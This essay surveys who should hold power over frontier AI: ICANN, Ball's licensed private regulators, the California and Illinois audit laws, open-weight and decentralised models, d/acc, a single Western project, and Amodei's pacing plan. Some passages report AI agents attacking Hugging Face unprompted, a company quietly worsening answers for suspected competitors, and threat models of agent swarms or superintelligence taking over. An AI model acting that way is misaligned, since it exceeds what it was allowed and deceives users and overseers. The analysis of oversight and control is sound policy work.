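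Until 2016, ICANN worked under a contract with the US Commerce Department, whose officials approved changes to the master list of top-level domains. When the contract ended, groups representing the domain industry, users and governments gained the power to remove directors and reject budgets. In 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's .ru domain, and ICANN refused. But ICANN is based in California and has to obey the law there. In 2020 the state's attorney general urged it to block the sale of the .org registry to a private equity firm, and it did so about two weeks later. No government has formal final authority over ICANN, but American authorities have more legal leverage over it than others do.

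### Consultation with a better name

In a consultation, outsiders take part but don't vote. For example, SB 813, a California law of September 2026, requires a state agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies (enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The groups help to identify standards for auditors, but the agency decides which criteria to adopt.

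Governments tend to control international meetings on AI, even when those meetings are described as multistakeholder. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) drew on public documents and his own attendance at UN debates and summits on military AI up to mid-2025. Companies and civil society groups take part in these processes, which can blur the difference in rank between them and states. He finds that states nonetheless remain the "decisive decision-makers" in setting the agenda, negotiating the text and carrying out what they have agreed.

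Natorski studied multilateralism, which he defines as coordination among states, so his finding that states are in charge isn't surprising. The commitments he examined are also non-binding. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) argues that AI is moving economic and political power from governments to companies, and notes that by 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford tracked. Both can be right, because governments control the wording of international declarations while firms control the models. A charity that wins a seat at a UN meeting gains some influence over the declarations.

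### Ball's private regulators

The most detailed plan for giving private bodies real authority comes from Dean Ball, the drafter of the Trump administration's AI plan. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, sets out a system that works as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission. Some seats go to the heads of agencies with AI expertise, and Congress and the president fill the others, ideally with people from outside government.
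2. The commission licenses private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and can show that they are independent of the industry. It judges their competence but doesn't write their standards.
3. Each body publishes standards for safety and security. A developer can choose one of the bodies or stay out of the system.
4. The body audits each developer that joins, once a year, and certifies those that meet its standards.
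5. People harmed by someone's misuse of a certified developer's model can't sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that covers negligence and other civil wrongs.
6. The body can withdraw a developer's protection, and the commission can withdraw the body's licence.

A developer loses the protection by being reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection also covers only misuse by others, so if a model escaped from a company's test environment and defrauded strangers, the victims could still sue the company. Ball would accept weaker versions, such as one that applies only when the damage is below $500 million.

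Ball wants several private bodies because he distrusts a single regulator. AI companies would try to influence it, as would lawyers, teachers, doctors and others whose work AI threatens. Congress might also underfund it. Ball's example is the office that enforces export controls on AI chips, which has lacked adequate funding and modern computers even though both parties support its work. Competing bodies could try different methods, including automated audits by AI, and developers could leave one that became slow or needlessly expensive.

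Developers could also leave a regulator that became strict. Ball's remedy is to make all the clients of a lax regulator lose their protection together. Suppose Companies A and B both join Regulator C because it is lenient, and B's model then causes a major harm. The commission can revoke C's licence, which strips both companies of their protection. Company A therefore has a reason to avoid C from the start. Ball admits that this remedy is blunt, and he thinks that will keep the commission from using it except after serious misconduct.

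Ball's plan is only partly multistakeholder. It requires the private bodies to be independent of industry, but it doesn't reserve seats on them for civil society, and a small firm of engineers could qualify. The government can't overrule an individual certificate, though it can close the body that issued it.

### Would private bodies cross borders more easily?

Ball sees no way to establish a global AI authority at present, because the United States and China are rivals and every country has a right to decide how to use the technology. He wants the United States to build a system that works at home and that other countries could adopt when an opportunity arises. He thinks private organisations suit this because they "operate more readily across international lines than do governments". Under his plan, the same body could also serve developers in many American states, so they would not face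 a different inspection in each.

He gives little evidence for the international claim, but it is plausible for standards and audits. Accountancy firms work in most countries, and private classification societies inspect ships worldwide for owners and insurers. A multistakeholder body could offer the same audit in different countries without a treaty.

The reward for joining is harder to extend across borders because it depends on national law. A certificate that prevents a lawsuit in Texas would not prevent one in a German court unless Germany changed its law. ICANN has worldwide reach because nearly everyone's computers rely on the same master list. Ball's bodies would have nothing comparable to offer in a country that hadn't authorised them.

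### What California and Illinois enacted

SB 813 originally resembled Ball's plan. The March 2025 draft called the private bodies "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the state attorney general would have designated them, and a developer could have used their certificate as a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Despite the name, the draft did not require the bodies to be multistakeholder, since essentially any entity could apply.

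Legislators then rewrote much of the bill. According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), they first reduced the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, then replaced the attorney general with a new state commission, and finally replaced the commission with an existing department, the Government Operations Agency. A version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed would have covered both audits of compliance with state law and assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The final definition of a covered audit includes only compliance.

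Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The agency has until the start of 2028 to set criteria for the private bodies, which the statute now calls "independent verification organizations". The company under assessment may pay them at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing a body, taking account of conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity. The 2025 draft had also allowed removal when a certified model caused significant harm, but the final list omits this ground.

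The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary, and a developer that hires one of these bodies gets no immunity. In a lawsuit, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer might still want an audit to reassure corporate customers or to use as evidence in court, but these are much weaker incentives than the one Ball proposed.

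AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must register. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not judge their own work or assign anyone who had a significant role in the subject of the audit at the company during the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law forbids them from seeking or accepting one only while the audit is under way, so an auditor who hopes to join the company later still has a reason to be lenient. The auditor gives its report to the company, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it.

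Illinois went further in July by making audits compulsory. Under SB 315, a frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance annually (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must have access to all the necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law also has rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of their reports, and that neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

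Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a state agency must list any federal rules, including rules on audits, that are at least equivalent to Illinois's, so that complying with them can satisfy the state's requirements. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license verification bodies and require large developers to use them. This would combine Ball's licensed private bodies with a legal requirement like Illinois's.

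| | Who decides | Who pays | What a government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN | A board that internet groups mostly choose | Domain companies, through fees | Give advice, or use ordinary law |
| Ball's private bodies | Each body, by its own standards | Private funders, probably including developers | License a body and revoke the licence |
| California's verification organisations | Each organisation, under state criteria | Often the company under assessment | Designate, suspend or remove them |
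| Illinois auditors | The auditor reports on compliance | The developer | Require the audit and set rules for it |

Only ICANN guarantees several kinds of stakeholder a vote. The others are better described as private inspectors with varying amounts of state supervision.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, as Amodei had proposed in an essay, and OpenAI promised to do the same. An on-site evaluator could see a dangerous ability emerge during training and ask the engineers about it the same day, whereas an annual auditor mostly reconstructs what has already happened.

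But evaluators working inside a company have no say in its decisions if they can't delay a training run or a release. The outside auditors in the White House Accord have the same weakness. These arrangements also rest on the companies' own promises. Unless a contract or a law protects the evaluators, a company could end the arrangement when they became inconvenient, which is when the public would most want them there.

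### Capture

The history of SB 813 gives critics a good example of how a private regulator might serve the people who run it. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, told the Senate committee that probably only a handful of entities, including itself, had the expertise to qualify as regulators. Ball's paper lists him as a fellow at Fathom. A likely regulator was therefore helping to design the role it might fill, though this doesn't make Ball's argument wrong. Under the 2025 draft, each body would have audited its own independence, and the attorney general could not have modified its plan. The enacted law leaves the criteria to a state agency, which is a clear improvement.

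How auditors are paid is a harder problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later collapsed. An AI auditor that depends on a few rich clients would face similar pressure to please them. California's ban on tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result helps, but a client unhappy with an audit can still hire a different auditor the next year.

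Ball would rely on the threat of revoking a body's licence. That threat is credible if there are many bodies, but much less so if Fathom was right that only a handful could do the work. Accounting has had this problem since Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, which left four large firms and gave American officials good reason to avoid destroying another. If one AI regulator had certified most of the leading developers, revoking its licence would expose almost the whole industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission might look for an excuse not to do it.

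Ball's best reply is that industries capture government regulators too, and nobody can switch to a competing government. He also suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry. These rules would reduce personal conflicts of interest but not a body's dependence on its clients. A levy on all developers, with the commission assigning the auditors, would address that dependence more directly. But developers could then no longer choose their regulator, which would remove most of the competition Ball values.

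### Who answers for a mistake?

If a certified model helps someone commit a serious crime, the victims will want to know whom to hold responsible. The Senate committee objected that immunity makes injured people absorb losses that others caused and removes a reason for companies to be careful. Ball answers that lawsuits are a poor way to govern a technology with so many uses, and that nobody sues the telephone company when a swindler uses the phone. He adds that a jury with no knowledge of AI might set the standard for the whole industry, and that only about half of the money from tort awards reaches victims, compared with about 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

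That comparison helps Ball's critics, because the vaccine scheme compensates people as an alternative to suing the manufacturer, while his plan has no compensation fund. Victims could still sue whoever misused the model, but that person may be penniless or impossible to find. California was probably right to drop the immunity, although its voluntary scheme then had little to offer developers.

Private bodies also lack a public mandate. Voters can't dismiss a certifier, and it is hard to say who represents "civil society" or how anyone would remove a bad representative. ICANN let internet users around the world elect five directors in 2000, then abandoned the experiment. Few people mind, because most of its work is narrow and technical. But controlling frontier AI involves political judgements, such as how much risk of a biological attack to accept in return for better medical research. Ball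 thinks legislatures should settle conflicts between competing interests, which is why he confines his private bodies to physical harm and loss of property, but even within those limits somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The powers on offer

Of the five powers, these proposals mainly give multistakeholder bodies a small share of rule-making. Ball's bodies would write standards, but only for developers that volunteered. In Illinois, the legislature makes the rules and the auditor checks compliance. Auditing isn't one of the five powers, but it can change how others use theirs, since a damaging report might prompt a regulator to act or customers to leave.

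None of the plans would transfer ownership or operation of the AI systems. Auditors and embedded evaluators can see the systems, but they don't decide who else may use them. Ball's plan comes closest to giving a body the power to stop a developer, because it allows a certificate to be withdrawn, but a developer that lost its certificate could keep selling its model at greater legal risk.

ICANN has more power over domain names than a similar body would have over frontier AI. If ICANN refuses to add a domain to the master list, the domain won't work for most people. A frontier developer doesn't need a place on any such list to train or sell a model. The closest equivalents to the list are advanced chips and large data centres, which states and firms control. A legislature could give a multistakeholder body similar power by making its certificate a condition of release, but the legislature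 could later repeal the law.

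## Open communities with no central holder

Some people want nobody to have the power to withhold a frontier AI model, even though a licence or certificate can't be a condition of release without that power. They think no government, company or international body can be trusted with frontier AI, so as many people as possible should be able to run and change the systems. Believers in markets also distrust officials but would leave each firm in charge of what it builds. The "no one" answer is almost the opposite of open access, because it would keep the systems out of everybody's hands.

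In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski (2026), a co-founder of the software company Databricks, gives an example of that risk. Anthropic had a policy that could quietly worsen its product's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Researchers complained, and the company reversed it. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its own to make.

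### Three versions of decentralisation

"Decentralised AI" can mean publishing a model's weights, training a model on many people's machines, or giving a community ownership of the data, computers or models. A project can do one of these without the others.

| Version | What spreads | What may stay in a few hands | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Running and modifying the model | Training the next model and deciding whether to publish it | Meta's Muse Spark Open |
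| Training on separately owned machines | The computing work | The code and the choice of data | Covenant-72B |
| Community ownership | Votes or shares in the data, computers or models | Decisions, if a few members hold most of the votes | Gonka, a network for running models |

Distributed training has to work over slow connections. In an ordinary training run, thousands of chips in one data centre exchange corrections after every small step, which is impractical over the public internet. In distributed training, each participant takes a copy of the current model, trains it alone for many steps on part of the data, and sends back a compressed record of what changed. The network combines these records into a new version, and the process repeats. A network that pays participants also has to detect worthless results sent in to collect the money.

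Covenant-72B, released in early 2026, is among the largest models trained this way. It has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, which gives 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Belfield's threshold for a very large run in 2024 was 10^26, roughly 200 times as much. Distributed training can produce useful models, but it is still far from producing frontier ones.

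Community ownership is harder to define because its supporters want to share different things. In Fortune (2026), the founders of Gonka describe a "community-governed" network whose members contribute chips. They compare it to Bitcoin, which has no central bank, and say it doesn't have to beat the big cloud companies as long as it gives customers an alternative. They have an obvious interest in the idea. Gonka is designed to run models rather than train them, so its members still need someone else to supply a model.

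Konwinski wants a research commons, in which universities, companies and public funders would give independent scientists enough computing power to work at the frontier. He accepts that its budget wouldn't match those of the largest labs, and he doesn't want openness at all costs. The commons would spread research more widely than it is now, but somebody would have to decide which scientists got the computing power, so it is closer to a new public institution than to having no central holder.

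### Who has which power after a release

Publishing weights is by far the most common of the three, and Meta's release of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026 shows how it affects each of the five powers.

When Meta publishes a model, other people own copies of it, but Meta still owns its data centres and its unpublished models. What others may do with their copies depends on the licence. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), written by eighteen experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, points out that many open models don't meet the established definition of open-source software, which requires licences to allow nearly any use. Engineers also can't analyse a model's behaviour from its weights as fully as they can analyse a program from its code.

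Releasing a model's weights lets many people run it, though not everybody. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. The inactive parameters still take up memory, as Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) explains, so at one byte per parameter the weights need 816 gigabytes. Two top-end Apple desktop computers together have about a terabyte of memory, so a small company could run the model, but most households couldn't. Many users will rent it from a hosting company, which can cut them off.

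Nobody can now stop people who have a copy of the weights and suitable hardware from using the model. Meta and governments still make most of the rules, however. Meta tested the model against its own release criteria and gave it extra safety training because outsiders would be able to modify it, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). Governments can still punish people who misuse it. But the Trump administration told developers in August that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two people quoted in The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). The tests would therefore exclude the only models that nobody can withdraw after release.

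Once a model's weights are public, nobody has the power to stop its use. In June, a government letter led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for every customer. A similar letter to Meta could end downloads of an open model from its website, and officials could press American hosting companies to drop it, but someone abroad with a copy on their own machine could keep using it and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Bateman and colleagues warn that harm from open weights can be irrevocable, and very hard to monitor or restrict with the technology available when they wrote.

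All this followed from one company's decision, and that company can still keep its next model closed. The public can use the released model permanently, but that model is going out of date and the public has no say over its successor. So when a firm calls itself "open", it may be describing a release policy that it can change.

### Meta changes its mind, twice

Meta was once the best-known American company publishing model weights, through its Llama models. After reorganising its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, it went back to releasing closed models (Mint, *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*). On 10 August 2026 it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop. Muse Spark Open followed two months later. Meta offers its strongest models, Muse Wonder, only through its own service.

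Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the policy in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on the day of the August release. He argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict. He concludes that safety depends on a balance of power, in which people with capable AI check one another and the institutions above them. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but that courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one.

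Most of the plan concerns access, though. Meta would offer billions of people a personal AI agent, free or at low cost, with a private mode that even Meta could not read. Customers would direct their agents, but Meta would still own and operate most of the system. On weights, Zuckerberg promises only to "resume releasing some open source models". He also wants leading labs to give the government early versions of their models during training. He says Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for each release. They are some check on a founder who controls the company, but they don't represent its users.

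His position is weakest on AI that improves itself. He concedes that such a system, running on a fraction of the world's computers, might become efficient enough to be more powerful than everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta and other willing companies build large amounts of computing capacity and devote most of it to ordinary people's goals. The balance of power would then depend on a few large firms keeping a promise, which is what people who distrust institutions hoped to avoid.

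### Who supplies the open models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The estimate is based on test results, which can overstate the ability of a model whose developers prepared it for well-known tests. It also can't include unreleased systems. Even so, it suggests that a company that withholds a dangerous ability may gain only months of safety.

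Four months can still matter a lot commercially. Zuckerberg says even a two-month lead is incredibly valuable, because people always want the most advanced model. A community that relies on published weights will usually be behind the companies it hopes to balance.

Chinese firms lead in open weights. The Straits Times reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash perform close to the top American systems. In Meta's own comparison, reported by Arab 48, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a programming test and Kimi K3 scored 85, though Meta's model did better on a test of choosing and using software tools. Zuckerberg blames restrictions on the data that American firms may use for training. He opposes keeping Chinese open models out of the United States but supports limits on selling advanced chips to China. Because Chinese firms lead, access to open AI in countries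 such as Brazil or Kenya may depend on the Chinese government, which could block new releases even though it couldn't take back weights already published.

Distribution is even more concentrated. Most developers find open models through Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than three million of them and has 18 million users, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). On 3 September the chip designer Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy the site for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that developers wouldn't need its chips to use the site and that the site would still welcome models from every company. Critics replied that Nvidia could still make models run fastest on its own hardware.

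The companies expect to close the sale in the first half of 2027. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that the Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". Nvidia couldn't make a popular model disappear, because other sites can host copies of the same files, but it could influence which models developers notice and how easily they run them.

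### The case for many AI powers

If one organisation controls the only superintelligence, everything depends on that organisation. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this a unipolar outcome and compares it with a multipolar one, in which many people and AI systems hold power. Its author works for the Foresight Institute, which funds decentralised projects.

The essay argues mostly by listing what could go wrong with a single holder. The holder might fix its values in place for good. Ruthless people would compete to run it, and a mistake at the centre would affect everyone. The holder would probably test its AI for deception less thoroughly than a whole industry would. A country that expected a rival to take over the world might also attack first, even if the takeover was only a rumour. The essay concedes that a multipolar world has its own dangers, including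 cheap biological weapons and constant attempts to seize power, and concludes only that such a world deserves more study.

*The Polarity Problem*, a draft academic paper, suggests that several superintelligences would probably be safer than one, because humans would be less likely to lose all their power. This is plausible if the systems need human allies against each other, but less so if they can make deals among themselves and leave humans out.

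Neither argument requires open weights. A world with five rival companies or five national laboratories would also be multipolar, and most people would still have no control over any of the systems. The case for many AI powers therefore supports having more than one holder, but control by everyone needs a further argument.

### Goertzel's network

Ben Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, supplies one. He is an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build AGI, and in June 2026 he argued that his own design would be the safest way to do it. He thinks the choice between open and closed AI depends on seven "hinges":

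- Chokepoint: whether AGI needs giant data centres that governments can find and watch.
- Observability: whether people can see what the system is doing and whether it has rewritten itself.
- Takeoff: whether self-improvement is gradual or sudden.
- Forkability: whether someone can take a working copy and use it alone.
- Lead-scaling: whether a large network stays ahead of a small group that breaks away.
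- Offence and defence: whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.
- Stewardship: whether those in charge mean well and are good enough at the job.

Anthropic has called for an option to pause development, which would work only if inspectors could find the machines. Goertzel is building Hyperon, a system that combines neural networks with logical reasoning and is meant to run on ordinary computers around the world. The argument is that if AGI can run that way, nobody can enforce a pause, and the only choice left is between different kinds of decentralised system.

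Goertzel proposes AI that would draw much of its intelligence from a shared network, governed by its members under constitutional limits. The network would keep learning, with a common store of knowledge and a record of each participant's reputation. He thinks publishing weights alone makes a model too easy to fork, because anyone can download it, remove the safety training and develop it separately. In his design, a thief could copy the code but would lose the network's advantages and fall further behind as it grew.

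Goertzel himself names several weaknesses. A hostile state might rebuild enough of the network to no longer need it. Wealthy participants might gain control of the voting. Most seriously, a group planning a biological attack might need only an AI a tenth as capable as the whole network, if it was good at that one task.

If people need the network to get its full abilities, whoever governs the network can exclude them. That would restore some power to control access and stop the system, which is good for safety, but it would make the network a central holder with many members. The argument about the chokepoint also depends on the prediction that AGI can do without enormous data centres. Today's frontier models need them, and Hyperon has not yet shown that AGI will not.

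### Buterin and decentralised defence

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, founder of the Ethereum blockchain, worries mainly about whether attack is easier than defence, and less about who owns the systems. He thinks free societies do best when people can protect themselves, because when attack is easy, people either fight constantly or accept a strong ruler for protection. He therefore wants inventors to concentrate on defensive tools that don't hand power to a central authority, such as cheap air filters and virus detectors, vaccines with public recipes, and software that engineers can mathematically prove to be secure.

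He criticises supporters of decentralised AI who ignore this. Giving everyone powerful AI might prevent a dictatorship, but it leaves the world open to catastrophe if the technology favours attackers.

The objection he found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who said superintelligence might arrive before anyone had built these defences. He offers two ways to buy time. One is legal liability, mainly for users of AI, with some for the companies that develop it or offer it as a service. He would also consider liability for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, to give them a reason to secure it.

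If that wasn't enough, he would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Chips for large data centres would run only if they received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Any one of the three could start the pause by refusing to sign. The same signatures would cover every chip, so no government could quietly exempt its army.

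Buterin trusts individuals to run AI in normal times and international bodies to stop most of it in an emergency. His pause would exempt consumer computers, so someone running Muse Spark Open on two desktops would be unaffected. He calls both measures stopgaps because AI that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

### Misuse, and the defenders' reply

The main objection to open communities is that they include criminals and hostile governments. A company that hosts a closed model can watch for dangerous requests, ban a customer and repair a weak safeguard. It can do none of this for a copy of an open model running on somebody else's machine. Closed models fail too, so the fair measure of an open release is its marginal risk, which is Bateman and colleagues' term for the danger it adds beyond what people could already do with search engines and existing models.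 In 2024, they knew of no compelling evidence that a major company had released an open model it clearly shouldn't have. Their judgement was tentative and predates models as good at hacking as Mythos.

Supporters answer that defenders need the same tools. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself because the closed models restricted cybersecurity work. But this doesn't show that everybody needs the weights. OpenAI or Anthropic could have given approved security teams a less restricted version, provided they approved the right teams in time.

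For cyberattacks, the defenders' case is fairly strong over the long run, because whoever finds a fault first can repair it, and one repair can protect millions of machines. Zuckerberg adds that the police and the armed forces will have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models. Defence is harder just after a release, when attackers may use a new ability before a hospital or a small town has updated its systems.

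The case is much weaker for biological weapons. A software company can release a fix overnight, but a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, and people may die in the meantime. Zuckerberg points out that bad actors have been able to get harmful compounds for decades and that attacks have been rare. He would control physical materials more tightly and speed up the approval of treatments. If harmful cases begin to appear, he says, "we should adjust our strategy". That plan is reasonable for a closed model, but with an open one the company could adjust only its future releases, and the model that caused the harm would still be in circulation.

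Bateman and colleagues suggest staged release for the riskiest models. A developer would begin with a small group of users and widen access as it learned what people did with the model, perhaps publishing the weights at the end. This would give defenders a head start, though it might be short because open rivals are only about four months behind. Someone would also have to choose the first users and decide when the model was safe to publish, and at present the company that built the model usually makes those decisions.

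## Answers that depend on circumstances

Buterin would trust a different holder in an emergency, so his view doesn't fit any one category. Many other people's views on frontier AI don't either. Firms know their systems best, governments can enforce rules, and nobody yet knows how dangerous the next models will be, so it is hard to argue that one holder should have every power whatever happens.

Most of these answers follow one of four patterns, and some combine several:

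- Different holders for different powers. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would have firms build the models, qualified outsiders test them, and a government agency block or withdraw any that posed an unacceptable risk.
- A first choice with a fallback. Bostrom backs his shareholder company because he doubts that governments would agree to a more inclusive United Nations project.
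- A sequence over time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagined governments agreeing on limits internationally before they regulated much at home. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in August 2026, it suggests that the reverse order may be better, partly because slower American progress would also slow China.
- A switch at a stated threshold. OpenAI's Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first.

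Splitting the powers between holders gives a mixed answer, which applies whatever happens. The other patterns are conditional and differ in what causes the change of holder. A fallback holder takes over because the preferred one is unavailable or has failed. In a sequence, people expect every stage to happen and use each to prepare for the next. With a threshold, a holder gives up power when the threshold is reached, even if it has done nothing wrong.

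### One Western project or several?

People who want a state-led project often assume that merging the leading labs would make AGI safer. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examine that assumption by comparing a single project for the United States and its allies with several competing ones.

A merger would probably reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also does some good by giving companies a reason to look for faults in their rivals' systems and to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible.

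The effect of merging Western AI projects on the race with China is less clear. Pooling computing power might lengthen the American lead, which would give the US more time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or try to slow the Americans by blockading Taiwan. A merged project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. Politicians who had created it to beat China could find it hard to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

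A single project could also be more or less secure than several. It would have fewer separate systems to defend and more help from government. But it would be a more valuable target, so spies might attack it earlier and more aggressively, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several small projects combined. The government could instead secure several companies, or require them to secure themselves. Davidson and Hadshar think a merger is more likely to keep the model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have more reason to try after a merger.

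Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. No rival would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, such as secretly training a model to serve one person. The merged project would have less reason to sell its best systems widely, and it would become more entangled with the US government. Its designers could add safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models or forbidding it to lobby. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that these would last, because a powerful enough project could ignore them. A competitor is a more reliable check because it competes to survive.

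They conclude that a single project is "probably net bad" but are very uncertain, and they list ways they could be wrong. Perhaps only a single project can be made secure enough. Regulation might fail to slow a race between companies, or China might lack the chips to speed up. The chance that AI itself takes over might also be higher than they believe (they put it below 10%). Someone who accepted all their reasoning but disagreed about one of these facts could prefer a single project.

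Davidson and Hadshar don't think merger is inevitable. If it were, there would be little point in arguing about it. Rising training costs favour fewer projects, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs.

They also think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than which arrangement is chosen. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would refine and sell them. Or several companies could keep building models but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable one. Both designs divide the powers between holders instead of giving them all to one.

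### An example with invented numbers

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a single project lowers the chance of a disastrous accident from 10% to 6%, because it races less, but raises the chance that somebody uses AI to seize power from 2% to 5%. The expected harm from each event is its probability multiplied by its severity, with the severity of an accident set at 1.

| | Several projects | One project |
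|---|---|---|
| Chance of a disastrous accident | 10% | 6% |
| Chance of a seizure of power | 2% | 5% |
| Expected harm if the two are equally bad | 10 + 2 = 12 | 6 + 5 = 11 |
| Expected harm if a seizure is 1.5 times as bad | 10 + 3 = 13 | 6 + 7.5 = 13.5 |

If a seizure of power and an accident are equally bad, one project is better. If a seizure is 1.5 times as bad as an accident, several projects are better. Let r be how bad a seizure is relative to an accident. The two arrangements are equally good when 10 + 2r = 6 + 5r, which gives r = 4/3. Two people who want to prevent both disasters and agree on every probability can still name different holders if one puts r at 1.2 and the other at 1.5.

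They can also disagree even if they weigh the harms the same way. If a merger lowered the chance of an accident only to 8%, the better option would change at r = 2/3, and several projects would be better even with equal harms (12 against 13). This is closer to the view of Davidson and Hadshar, who doubt that a merger would do much to prevent an AI takeover and worry a lot about coups. We learn less by asking such people which holder they trust than by asking for their probabilities and their r.

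### Amodei's three steps

The most discussed conditional answer of 2026 was *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive argued in September that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

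Amodei had not always favoured slowing down. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers. Now he believes an extra year or two of research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His plan addresses firms, industry and governments in turn:

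1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, continuing access like an employee's, as Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to do.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so they would need the government's permission.
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian states. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

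Amodei says the steps in his plan need not happen strictly in order. He wants legislation, but in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* he says that laws take time and that companies should meanwhile set standards together. Throughout, firms would still own and operate the systems, but more outsiders would have some say over how fast the firms work.

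Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) gives the government a larger role. It proposes five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Hot Air, 2026), a hostile commentary, reports that the government could block a model's training and internal use as well as its release. That would let the state stop a system while it was still in the laboratory.

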